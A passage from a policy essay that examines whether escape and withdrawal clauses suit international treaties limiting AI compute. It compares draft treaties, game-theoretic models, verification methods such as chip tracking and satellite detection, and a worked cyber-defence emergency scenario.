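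The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for such a ban, has an almost identical version. In its Article XV, however, an international agency alone supervises the removal of the chips. In the version by Scher and colleagues, members of the treaty's Executive Council also supervise it. The Council's first members are the United States and China, so each could help supervise the removal of the other's chips.

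This goes beyond any withdrawal clause that Scher and colleagues found in earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year. Scher and colleagues want high barriers because they fear that if one country left to race towards superintelligence, others would follow.

But the barriers make lawful withdrawal almost pointless. A member can leave its chips in monitored facilities and keep running existing AI systems, while a state that withdraws loses its chips and still can't build anything dangerous. A government that wants to build advanced AI would do better to keep its chips and defy the treaty, so in Rosendorff and Milner's terms, the penalty for leaving lawfully is too high. The clause might still help the remaining members, because a state that gives notice and then refuses to surrender its chips reveals its intentions up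 to a year before it could lawfully leave.

The draft treaty relies on force to deter states from defying it. Article XII lets any member take "Protective Actions" against a state that is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that state belongs to the treaty. These can include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres, though normally only after milder measures such as sanctions. Under Article XV, a state that leaves the treaty remains exposed to these actions.

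Article XII is the part of the draft that most resembles a derogation, although it releases a state from the normal duty not to attack other countries and leaves the compute limit in place throughout. A state that uses it must have credible evidence of the danger, keep its actions necessary and proportionate, publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and stop once the threat is over. The other members promise not to retaliate, much as trading partners tolerate a safeguard. The Executive Council reviews the state's actions afterwards, and the United States and China would sit on the council even when it reviewed their own attacks.

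A government that needed relief from the compute limit itself, for example because its companies were losing business, would have to persuade the council to change the treaty. Amendments require consensus among the council's members, so at first the United States and China would each need the other's consent. Maggi and Staiger call this a property rule. Scher and colleagues see it as an advantage, because it keeps short-term pressure from weakening the limits.

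They also list ways to make leaving physically difficult. The United States and China could each install switches in the other's chip facilities that could shut them down permanently. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, or states could move important AI infrastructure to third countries, where others could confiscate it. The draft uses none of these measures. The switches would also let either superpower cripple the other's AI industry in an unrelated dispute.

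### A treaty that restricts only dangerous models

Scholefield and colleagues list no escape, suspension or withdrawal clause among their recommendations. Their paper is an outline, and they may not have reached that stage. If a treaty followed the outline exactly, states would have to rely on the Vienna Convention, which makes it difficult to leave a treaty that has no exit clause.

Scholefield and colleagues reject the common exclusions. The Council of Europe's convention leaves out national defence, but their proposed agreement would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones. Several of the proposals they reviewed would ban companies from training the most powerful models but let a joint international laboratory do so. Scholefield and colleagues would not make that exemption.

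The proposed treaty needs an escape clause less than a ban does, because it stops a project only after examiners have found an unacceptable risk. Political pressure would then shift to the examiners. Each country's own institute may have to do the most sensitive tests on the models developed there, since these require security clearance and access to a model's inner workings. A government that didn't want to stop a national champion could press its institute to find the risk acceptable, and then it wouldn't need an escape clause. Under the proposal, an international body could inspect data centres and similar sites to reduce suspicion between states, but the institutes would still judge the risk.

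### Finke's five-year term

Finke examined eight treaties on arms and the environment and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. He therefore recommends an agreement that ends after five years. A new organisation would spend that time working out *relaxation conditions*, the circumstances in which the parties could safely raise the compute limit. If the parties can't agree on the conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

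Finke takes this two-step design from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Its parties did not know enough to commit to emission cuts, so they committed to research first. Because AI develops much faster, he would impose the limit at once and postpone only the decision on how to relax it. The conditions for relaxing it would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social upheaval.

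Since an extension also needs agreement, a state that wanted the limit gone could apparently make it lapse by refusing every proposal. Finke suggests that if unanimity looks unlikely, negotiators could let some signatories decide for all. He also concedes that developers who expect the agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing, as Japan did when it planned the *Yamato* before the naval limits ended.

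Finke rates each way of relaxing, ending or leaving the agreement on four qualities. *Accuracy* is whether a condition reflects the real level of risk, even when interested parties try to manipulate it. *Verifiability* is whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met. *Sovereignty* is how much control a condition leaves to each state. *Precedent* is how well similar conditions have worked before.

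| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
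| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Finke considers accuracy the most important quality, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. If these are weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1, and ratings of high, medium and low score 3, 2 and 1, progress in preparedness comes first with 23 points, and withdrawal comes last of the six fully rated conditions with 17. The weights are invented, but the ranking shows why he treats withdrawal as a concession to sovereignty. There is no agreed way to measure preparedness yet, however. A condition based on incidents is easier to check but also easier to manipulate, because someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents deliberately.

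Finke includes a right to withdraw because a country outside the agreement might catch up, and he bases the notice period on how quickly that country could build a data centre for its chips. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt data centre is twelve months. With four months' notice, a signatory that reacted immediately could exceed the limit by the time the quickest outsider had finished building. Scher and colleagues want twelve months' notice because they worry about the state that leaves. Under Finke's proposal, the other signatories would have only four months' warning of any departure, whatever the reason for it.

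If no outside country could develop advanced AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. He bases this on the disputes over withdrawals from the NPT and the ABM Treaty, and on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. But the naval treaty is a poor example, because it had a withdrawal clause and ended when Japan used it.

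## Whether the argument for escape clauses holds for limits on AI

None of the four proposed treaties lets a single state exceed a compute limit for a time. The trade theory gives a reason to allow this only if its assumptions fit AI. Rosendorff and Milner assume that governments will keep dealing with each other, that the harm from an escape ends when the escape does, and that domestic pressure rises and falls unpredictably. They also assume that a government can accept a penalty that others can see, and that the two governments are alike.

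Much of the recent evidence comes from a debate about Plan A, a proposal that the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, published in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. The United States and China would agree to hold back progress in AI software while both kept building data centres.

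### Whether the game goes on

A government keeps a self-enforcing agreement because it wants the benefits of future cooperation. That reason disappears if it can win outright in the meantime. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a post from a research organisation broadly sympathetic to the plan, describes how this could happen if AI systems can do AI research. A country that secretly set enough of them to work might have superintelligence within a week and a lead that nobody could reverse. It would not care about losing later cooperation, and a country that feared its rival might do this would be tempted to move first.

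Nobody knows whether progress could be that fast. Even in a slower race, an agreement is worth less if its members expect it to collapse. *Five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by one of the plan's co-authors, reports a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years, or just under 7 per cent a year. In the worked example of the trade model, adding this yearly risk lowers the discount factor from 0.8 to about 0.75, and the highest price a government would pay to escape in a severe year falls from about 5.4 to 4.3. An escape clause could still work, but with less room for error.

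The game may also become more dangerous as it goes on. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries, a leader and a follower, that stop improving their AI but continue safety research. The follower starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch the halted leader, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. But since both countries keep adding chips, it would need only 8.6 months if it resumed after a year and 5.7 if it resumed after two, although the visible gap between them hasn't changed.

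Suppose a treaty let any party suspend the pause for six months. Early on, a leader that kept to the pause would still be ahead when the follower's suspension ended. After two years, the follower could use the same six months to overtake it. The permitted suspension would therefore have to get shorter over time, whereas a trade safeguard may last four years no matter when a government applies it. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, including the assumption that compute doubles every six months, so the timings are not forecasts.

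### Whether a lapse can be undone

When a government lifts a temporary tariff, its partner's exporters can usually start selling again. But a training run above a compute limit produces a model that can still exist after the limit is restored. The government can delete its own copy, but other countries can't be sure that nobody copied the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Scher and colleagues point out that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by being run, governments have to control the use of AI as well as its training. A single lapse could therefore leave the original limit too weak for everybody.

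A lapse in a ban on research would be even harder to reverse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, after a one-year suspension of the ban, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would permit models as capable as those that previously needed 3 × 10²⁴, even if the ban were restored. A single discovery could reduce the computation needed by more. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by a factor of 7.2.

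Under Plan A, the growing stock of chips, which Forethought compares to dry tinder, makes a breakdown of the agreement more dangerous each year. Total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the plan's estimate, each tenfold increase makes an AI-driven burst of progress about five times as fast. A burst that would take a year without this growth could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

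Gan's example gives some reason to doubt that every lapse is decisive. A follower that secretly advances throughout a 36-month pause passes the halted leader. But the leader restarts on schedule, and because its research is much faster, it is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. A lapse by the weaker country would be decisive only if that country could exploit its temporary lead at once, for example by disabling the leader's data centres.

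### A lasting advantage in the worked example

In the arms-control version of the worked example, the partner might leave the treaty if a lapse put it permanently behind. A lasting advantage also makes the clause more tempting to use. The numbers in the following extension are invented for illustration.

In the original example, a year of cooperation is worth 2 to each government and a year of conflict 0. A government gains 1 by escaping in an ordinary year and 15 in a severe one. Suppose each escape also transfers a lasting advantage, worth *a* in every later year, from the partner to the government that escapes. With a discount factor of 0.8, that advantage is worth 0.8/0.2 × *a*, or 4*a*, today. The temptation to escape in an ordinary year therefore rises from 1 to 1 + 4*a*. The penalty for invoking the clause must exceed this to deter unjustified escapes.

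The highest price that a government would pay to escape in a severe year stays at about 5.4, even as the advantage from escaping grows. I assume that the government gains the same advantage whether it pays and stays in the treaty or breaks it, so the advantage doesn't affect that choice. Each government is also as likely to lose from its partner's future escapes as to gain from its own, so the treaty is worth the same to it as before.

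| Lasting advantage per year (*a*) | Lowest price that deters escapes in ordinary years | Highest price a government would pay in a severe year | Is there a workable price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.4 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5.4 | Yes |
| 1 | 5 | 5.4 | Barely |
| 1.5 | 7 | 5.4 | No |

Once *a* exceeds about 1.1, a little over half the value of a year's cooperation, no price makes governments escape only in real emergencies. Any price low enough for a government to pay in an emergency is also low enough to make escaping worthwhile every year. The limit falls to about 0.8 if the calculation includes years in which both governments escape.

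The result would change if the partner could wipe out the advantage by leaving the treaty and building. The limit on *a* would then depend on the partner's patience, and a single escape would make the partner leave if *a* were above about 1.3. An advantage that fades does much less damage. If it halved every year, a workable penalty for using the clause would exist until *a* reached about 3.3. So whether an escape clause works in an AI treaty depends less on setting the right penalty than on making sure the gains from an escape don't last.

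### Whether pressure at home comes and goes

Organised industries would press for relief from a compute limit, as they do from low tariffs. Forethought notes that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its products. Forethought expects far stronger resistance to any punishment that destroyed data centres and factories.

Rosendorff and Milner's escape clause is meant for temporary pressure, but Nvidia and the AI companies will always have an interest in selling and using more chips. A government under constant pressure would invoke the clause as often as the treaty allowed. Having to wait before using it again would do little to deter the government if one escape was enough to train the model it wanted.

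Elections and public opinion are less predictable. Forethought worries that presidents will change and that support for a pause may fade. Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, sees growing public unease about AI, but much of it concerns harms, such as unemployment, that have not yet appeared and may never appear. Support for a limit could fall if these harms don't occur, but if they do, voters may demand a stricter limit, and an escape clause doesn't help a government facing that demand.

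Security agencies could also press for an escape, though they rarely lobby in public, so it is hard to tell how strongly they would do so. They might argue, as McBride and Thierer (2025) do in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, that technological dominance is essential to American security and that AI already strengthens the country's cyber defences and autonomous weapons. An AI treaty would also restrict private companies that lead the technology and have their own reasons to oppose it, so it is unlikely to have the calm domestic politics that Rosendorff and Milner see in arms control.

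The pressure could also hit several governments at once. The emergency Finke has in mind, a country outside the agreement catching up, would threaten every signatory. A joint decision to loosen the limit would suit this case better than individual escapes.

### Whether a government can pay, and others can see it

In trade, a government that uses an escape clause can compensate its partner by lowering another tariff. Under an AI treaty, it could give up some computing power for a time, pay for safety research or share the model it trained while using the clause. Sharing the model looks the most promising because it also reduces the lasting advantage the government gains from training it.

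Plan A would go further and publish the training code and algorithms of all AI companies. The co-author's post argues that this would remove much of the reason to race, since competitors could copy any improvement. Publication would also help secret projects outside the deal. The co-author estimates that 38 per cent of total progress would leak to them in a usable form, compared with 24 per cent if selected auditors filtered the information and 7 per cent under strict secrecy. These are rough personal estimates, but they show why sharing knowledge as compensation is riskier than cutting a tariff.

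A government accepts the penalty for using an escape clause only if refusing would leave it worse off. In the trade model, the threat is that cooperation ends, and the partner loses nothing by carrying it out once it expects the other side to cheat. Plan A relies on a much more expensive threat. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. If either country broke the deal, the other could destroy the data centres within its reach.

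Forethought doubts that a government would respond to a breach by destroying its rival's data centres. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or race with both sets intact. Destroying them would also leave China weaker relative to the United States. Under the plan, China would have 20 per cent of the world's compute by 2040 and the United States 35 per cent. If the data centres were destroyed, each side would have only the chips it had kept in reserve in case the deal collapsed. Those reserves would match the shares from before the deal, 8 per cent for China and 80 per cent for the United States, so China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth.

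Gan finds a similar problem with a milder threat, restarting development. In his main example, a government that restarts recovers a strategic position worth 1.2 at an extra cost and risk of 0.8, so the threat is credible. He then repeats the calculation for the AI Futures Project's much more dangerous scenario, where an immediate race has an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. A government that discovered cheating would rather wait than join that race, so the threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research, and the agreement can last only from then until month 10.4. If the race carries a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the start, but governments gain so little from cooperating that the agreement fails almost immediately.

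In these examples, punishment works only when the danger is small enough that countries dare to retaliate and large enough that they value the treaty. A tariff war has never been so dangerous that nobody dared to retaliate.

### Whether the parties are alike

The two governments in the trade model are identical, but the United States and China differ considerably. Finke puts the American lead in AI models at about seven months, and the United States also has far more compute. Each government knows roughly which of them would gain from a given rule.

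Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the features of Plan A that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, would make it unacceptable in Washington. China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. The two governments could fear the same catastrophe and still disagree about who should be ahead afterwards.

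An unequal agreement may still be possible. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models the decision to join as another round of the Prisoners' Dilemma, with one country ahead. Even a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race may prefer to join if it fears a catastrophe enough and doesn't value victory too highly. The country that is behind can also offer concessions to persuade the leader to join. It might offer an escape clause that is easier for the leader to use, though this would give the follower less reason to sign.

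Closer rivals would have less to argue about but also less time to react. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the gap between the countries a central variable in its model, because a leader can pause from a position of strength while a country behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up. Gan calculates that a follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12. In the main example, an agreement requires a margin of about 6.9 months, so these two countries could not sustain one unless monitoring became cheaper. An escape clause would shorten the margin further, because the leader would have to wait to see whether an open suspension was temporary.

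### Which obligations suit an escape clause

The assumptions behind the argument for escape clauses fail most clearly for a compute limit or a ban on research. Other AI obligations are more like tariff commitments, because a government can more easily make up for a lapse.

| Obligation | What a temporary lapse leaves behind | Fit with an escape clause |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting large training runs and accidents | Missing records, which the government can supply later | Good, unless other limits depend on the reports |
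| Testing models by a deadline | An untested model in use for a time | Good if the developer can withdraw the model |
| Restrictions on deployment | Customers who have come to rely on the model | Fairly good if the developer can withdraw the model |
| Ban on training above a limit | A more capable model, and perhaps copies of it | Poor |
| Ban on research into better algorithms | Knowledge that nobody can take back | Very poor |

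Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual path to their treaty that begins with obligations of the first kind. The United States and China would first make limited declarations about chips and research. Later they would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems, including the locations of their data centres, and notify each other before major training runs. During a military crisis, a government might reasonably refuse to reveal where its data centres are. An escape clause could let it withhold the report for six months, then require it to supply the missing information.

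Letting states suspend their reports works only while the reports serve to build confidence. Once the reports are used to check a compute limit, suspending them would weaken verification, as Russia's suspension of inspections under New START did.

A required testing period leaves more room for an escape clause. Suppose a treaty requires 90 days of independent tests before a company may release a powerful model, and a wave of cyberattacks hits hospitals that the model could help protect. The government could allow a release after ten days, continue the tests, and order the company to withdraw the model if it failed. The EU's AI Act already has a similar provision. But a company that publishes the model's weights can't withdraw it, so the clause should cover only models that run on the developer's own servers.

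### For and against flexibility

The main argument for an escape clause in an AI treaty is that some states might otherwise refuse to join. Finke adds that a signatory left with too little control over its own policy is more likely to violate the agreement, and that it takes a smaller loss of control to reach that point when states can't switch off one another's AI chips. Kucik and Reinhardt's findings on antidumping laws suggest that escape options can make governments more willing to join agreements.

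Scher and colleagues want barriers to leaving because they fear a race. The same fear applies to a temporary escape from the training limit, since the other parties could not safely assume that it would end. They would instead attract members by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. But they concede that barriers may not stop a determined state from leaving, as North Korea's departure from the NPT showed. They also expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Their treaty provides no temporary measure for that situation.

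McBride and Thierer reject international agreements to limit AI altogether. They argue that states cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, that such agreements will never bind authoritarian governments, and that rivals would use any American restraint to catch up. They also doubt that countries would let inspectors examine their models and code closely enough to verify compliance.

The theory of escape clauses starts from their claim about cheating. If governments break strict promises under pressure, a regulated suspension may be better than an open breach. Their worry about rivals catching up applies most strongly when only one country restrains itself. In Gan's model, a mutual pause keeps the gap between rivals constant, although the time a rival would need to close it can still change. Verification is the more serious problem, because a partner that can't see what a government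 does during an escape has no reason to tolerate it.

For a compute limit, the case against letting each state suspend its obligation looks stronger. Flexibility may lead more states to join and fewer to break the treaty, but a clause that creates a lasting advantage for states that use it would undermine both. Reporting and testing obligations have less of this problem, and some flexibility there could make a stricter training limit easier to accept.

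### Designs in between

Negotiators could set the limit above what developers currently use, as many governments do with tariff bindings, so that a government could respond to pressure without invoking an escape clause. AI developers would use up this margin quickly, however. A tenfold margin would last about 20 months if a country's largest training runs doubled every six months. The margin would also give the most freedom to the countries best able to use it, whereas Beshkar and Bond's work on tariffs suggests that the countries whose choices do the most harm to others should have the tightest limits.

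Scher and colleagues allow flexibility below their limit. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than recent models such as DeepSeek-R1 needed, but let developers train between 10²² and 10²⁴ with approval and monitoring. A government under pressure could therefore offer its companies faster approvals within that range without weakening the ban.

Parties could also loosen the limit together. Since everyone would receive the same permission, no country would gain an advantage by being the first to claim an emergency. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets a technical body adjust definitions and methods unless the Executive Council vetoes the change. A joint increase would still benefit the country with the most chips more than the others, and it would not help a government under pressure that the others didn't share. *AI 2040*, a critique of Plan A, calls the plan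 only half a deal because it lacks decision procedures. Parties would need such procedures to loosen the limit together, since a rule that requires everyone's consent lets a single government block the change.

Exemptions for agreed purposes could reduce the need for emergency relief. The Plan A co-author gives a ten-year slowdown a 50 per cent chance of leading to a great future if governments enforce it with harsh compute caps and no exemption for safety research, compared with 95 per cent for a well-run version of Plan A and 20 per cent for no slowdown. These are one advocate's guesses, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact figures. Researchers have less reason to ask for emergency relief if the rule already exempts safety research.

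An escape clause could also be limited to defence. Scher and colleagues expect a period in which AI systems can attack computer networks before anyone has used AI to secure them. A government under such an attack would have a strong case for training a model above the limit to find and repair weaknesses. The same model could find weaknesses in an enemy's networks, so the other parties could not rely on its declared purpose. The treaty could require the government to train and run the model in a jointly monitored facility, share the repairs with the other parties and surrender the weights when the emergency ended. These conditions would reduce the government's lasting advantage, but only if outsiders could confirm that no copy of the weights had left the facility.

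## How an emergency claim under an AI agreement could be checked

A government that used an escape clause to exceed a compute limit would have to satisfy the other parties that the emergency exists, that its departure from the limit stays within what it declared, that it has paid what the clause requires, and that it has returned to compliance. In Rosendorff and Milner's trade model, proof of payment is enough. But once an escape brings a lasting advantage, payment may no longer show that the emergency is real, so somebody has to examine the emergency itself, at some expense, as in models of costly verification.

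The arms-control formula of "extraordinary events", which Finke rates low for verifiability, gives an examiner few criteria for judging a claim. A clause that listed specific reasons for invoking it would be easier to check, and governments would probably push to include the three in the table.

| Claim | Evidence | Who holds it | How a government could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country outside the treaty is catching up | Satellite images, chip sales, the models that country releases | Intelligence agencies, chip makers | Pass off an industrial site as an AI data centre, or let the outsider obtain chips |
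| The country needs a stronger model for defence after an attack | Computer logs, samples of the attackers' code, tests of existing models | The victims, security firms, AI developers | Stage the attack, or make existing models look weaker than they are |
| The limit is causing economic or political strain at home | Unemployment figures, company accounts, polls and votes | Statistical offices, companies, the government itself | Adjust the figures, or encourage companies to announce job cuts |

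Several governments can independently check a claim about a country outside the agreement, because they all have reason to watch that country. But it has no duty to admit inspectors, and a building's power use doesn't show what the building is for. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that American energy statisticians identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,300 megawatts, and that smelters and chip factories also draw heavy, steady loads. Even a confirmed AI data centre may only be running existing models for customers. The treaty should also bar a government from relying on a threat it helped to create, for instance by ignoring chip smuggling. The WTO panel on Russian transit restrictions, by contrast, considered it irrelevant who had caused the emergency.

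Checking a claim about defence means establishing whether the attack happened and whether a stronger model would help. Companies hold much of the evidence on both. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) point out that private firms control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. Public incident reports are a poor substitute. Finke cites a database that attributed 211 of the 370 AI-related incidents it counted in 2025 to malicious actors, but he notes that it can be unclear whether an AI system, its user or its manufacturer caused the harm.

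Examiners could more easily test whether a stronger model would help. They could test existing models on 100 weaknesses of the kind the attackers used and count how many the models find and repair. If the models repair 90, the case for exceeding the limit is weak. The government would have an incentive to use its models badly in this test, so specialists from other countries should try them too.

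Domestic strain leaves the most public evidence of any reason for claiming an emergency, but it is the weakest reason. In Pelc's account of trade safeguards, the hardship must be severe and come from outside. Lost revenue at AI companies might be severe, but it would come from the treaty itself, and every party would have expected it when signing. Lobbies could also add to the pressure, as in Buzard's model. A treaty would do better to leave domestic strain out of any escape clause on training, and accept it at most as a reason to delay reporting or testing.

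### What the verification tools can show

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the declared uses of large amounts of computing power follow the rules, and that no undeclared uses exist. Both tasks matter when a government invokes an escape clause, because it could declare a modest run above the limit and carry out a larger one elsewhere.

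Finding undeclared uses starts with accounting for chips. New chips are fairly easy to follow because a handful of companies make the essential parts. Many existing chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable, but they expect roughly a million chips to remain unaccounted for.

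Satellites can find large data centres. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or water-cooled chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. One with a tenth of that capacity can use the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all those below. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10-megawatt threshold rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think a government trying to hide a site might conceal one much larger than 10,000 H100s.

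These detection limits are too loose for the compute limits in some proposals. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to carry out 10²⁴ operations, the most their treaty would allow for one training run. At the same efficiency, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s, a tenth of the size that satellites can reliably find, could reach that limit in about 12 days.

Inspectors can check more at declared sites. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use. Inspectors could then rerun parts of a declared training run to see whether the results match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would sit where a data centre connects to outside networks. It would record a hash of all the traffic in and out, which is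 a short code that changes whenever the data change. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic.

Most of this technology is unfinished, and Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around the chip-based and device-based checks until research advances substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Physical inspection is also ready for use, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes two more drastic options for parties that trust none of these methods. They can let the other side see everything that runs on the chips, or switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors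 confirm it.

### Why judging a reason is different

These tools compare a government's conduct with its own declaration or with a number in the treaty. They can help show that a departure stays within its declared terms and support part of the check that the government has returned to compliance. They provide almost no evidence about whether the government had a good reason to depart. The fingerprinting proposal explicitly sets aside which workloads a treaty should allow. Baker and colleagues likewise treat whether a technical rule achieves its purpose as a separate problem.

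The closest precedent for investigating a disputed claim on the ground is the special inspection of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Routine inspections cover the nuclear material and sites that a state has declared. If the agency considers the state's information inadequate, it can ask for access to other places. Samples its inspectors took in North Korea in 1992 suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. American satellite photographs then showed two sites that seemed to hold the waste. In February 1993 the agency's head, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection, and on the 25th the board of governors gave North Korea a month to comply. Fifteen days later, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

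The IAEA had enough evidence to act quickly but could not compel access. A government making an emergency claim has a reason to grant access, because it wants others to believe it. The treaty can put the burden of proof on that government, so that it loses its claim if it refuses access. Inspections go differently when the state wants them. In 1992, Romania's new government invited a special inspection, which revealed undeclared plutonium work under the old dictatorship.

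However, a government that is eager to prove its claim and controls the evidence will show examiners the parts that help its case. Romania's new leaders had little to lose by exposing their predecessors, but a government asking to exceed a compute limit would gain a powerful model if the examiners believed it. Examiners would therefore need to choose for themselves what they see, including which victims to interview and which logs to copy.

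### Ruling before the training run ends

Trade and human-rights bodies rarely rule on a disputed emergency claim within a month. The table gives the time from the complaint or request to the ruling.

| Body and case | Decision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights, Ukraine's 2022 request against Russia | Temporary order to refrain from attacks on civilians | 1 day |
| IAEA board, North Korea, 1993 | Demand for access | About 2 weeks |
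| European Court of Human Rights, Altan's detention in Türkiye | Judgment | 14 months |
| WTO, American steel safeguard of 2002 | Final ruling on appeal | 20 months |
| WTO, Russian transit restrictions | Panel report | About 2½ years |
| WTO, American steel tariffs of 2018 | Panel report | Over 4½ years |

The United States kept its 2002 steel safeguard tariffs throughout the dispute over them, lost, and lifted them in December 2003 without owing anything for the time they were in force. A government could finish many training runs during a delay that long.

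Both quick decisions were limited. The European Court ordered Russia to refrain from certain acts without deciding the whole case, and the IAEA board asked for access without determining what the sites contained. An AI treaty could likewise provide for a temporary answer within days and a full judgment later. For ordinary disputes, Scher and colleagues already propose that a state acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation.

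### An invented emergency, day by day

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations but lets a party exceed the limit for up to 90 days to defend itself against a serious cyberattack. The parties choose a panel of five experts in advance, and it decides by majority. The treaty and its deadlines are invented, but the training speeds follow the estimate by Scher and colleagues.

On day 1, attackers use previously unknown weaknesses to shut down hospitals and part of the electricity grid in Country A. A notifies the other parties and asks to train a defensive model with up to 4 × 10²⁴ operations. It names a data centre with 2,000 H100s, where inspectors already work. In return, it offers to switch off 4,000 other H100s for 90 days and to give every party the software repairs that the new model produces.

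By switching off the chips, A would lose more than seven times the computing time that the full training run needs. Switching chips off is an expensive way to verify compliance, but it works well as a concession, because inspectors can confirm that a chip has no power much more easily than they can tell what a running chip is doing. Inspectors should first start the chips to check that they work, because the draft by Scher and colleagues counts broken chips as working until officials certify their destruction. Without that check, a government could offer chips that were already broken. The repairs are useful to A's partners, but nobody could be sure that A had shared all of them.

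By day 3, inspectors have reviewed the training code and data, and A receives provisional authority to run only the first 10²⁴ operations, which take its 2,000 chips about six days. If the panel later rejects the claim, A has a model no larger than the ordinary limit allows. Limiting the provisional authority by days instead of operations would be much riskier. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change the compute limit at once if waiting would endanger security, and the change lasts 30 days before the Executive Council must approve it. The provision seems intended for tightening the limit, but its wording would also cover raising it. In 30 days, A could finish its whole run, which takes about 23 days, before any council member had a chance to object.

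On day 9 the run reaches 10²⁴ operations and pauses. The panel rules the next day. It has examined the hospitals' logs on site, and its experts have found that existing models repair only 30 of 100 test weaknesses. It accepts that the attack is real and that A needs a stronger model, but it can't tell how much stronger. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI system will be able to do before it is trained. The panel therefore authorises one more step of 10²⁴ operations and orders a new test at the end.

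The second step ends on day 16, when the model repairs 60 of the 100 weaknesses. After a day of tests, the panel allows another step, which ends on day 23 with the model repairing 85. The panel stops the run there, at three-quarters of what A asked for. Inspectors choose and run the tests themselves, since A would benefit if the model seemed to need more training.

Meanwhile, other inspectors check that the run stays within each step. The simplest method is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and the hours they have run. But the estimate by Scher and colleagues assumes that chips work at half their maximum speed. If A ran them faster, it could complete up to twice the permitted operations or train a second model on the spare capacity. Power readings would make the estimate more accurate, but Baker and colleagues list estimating how efficiently a cluster could run, and how much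 power it would then use, among the unsolved problems.

From day 23, the model works only inside the data centre. A's engineers bring in software for it to examine and take out only repairs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites the START treaty as a precedent and estimates that joint checks on everything passing through the gates should be possible within two years. The paper also proposes cameras that watch the chips. These measures mainly prevent anyone from moving hardware, but a person could carry out a large model's weights on a pocket-sized drive. The gate searches would therefore have to include people, and the device that records network traffic would have to cover the whole site.

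The permission expires on day 90. A stops using the model, surrenders the weights and restarts the chips it had switched off. When the panel certifies that A has done what the treaty requires, a waiting rule bars A from using the clause again for a year. The year starts at certification so that A gains nothing by delaying the handover.

### What secrecy and vetoes could do to the claim

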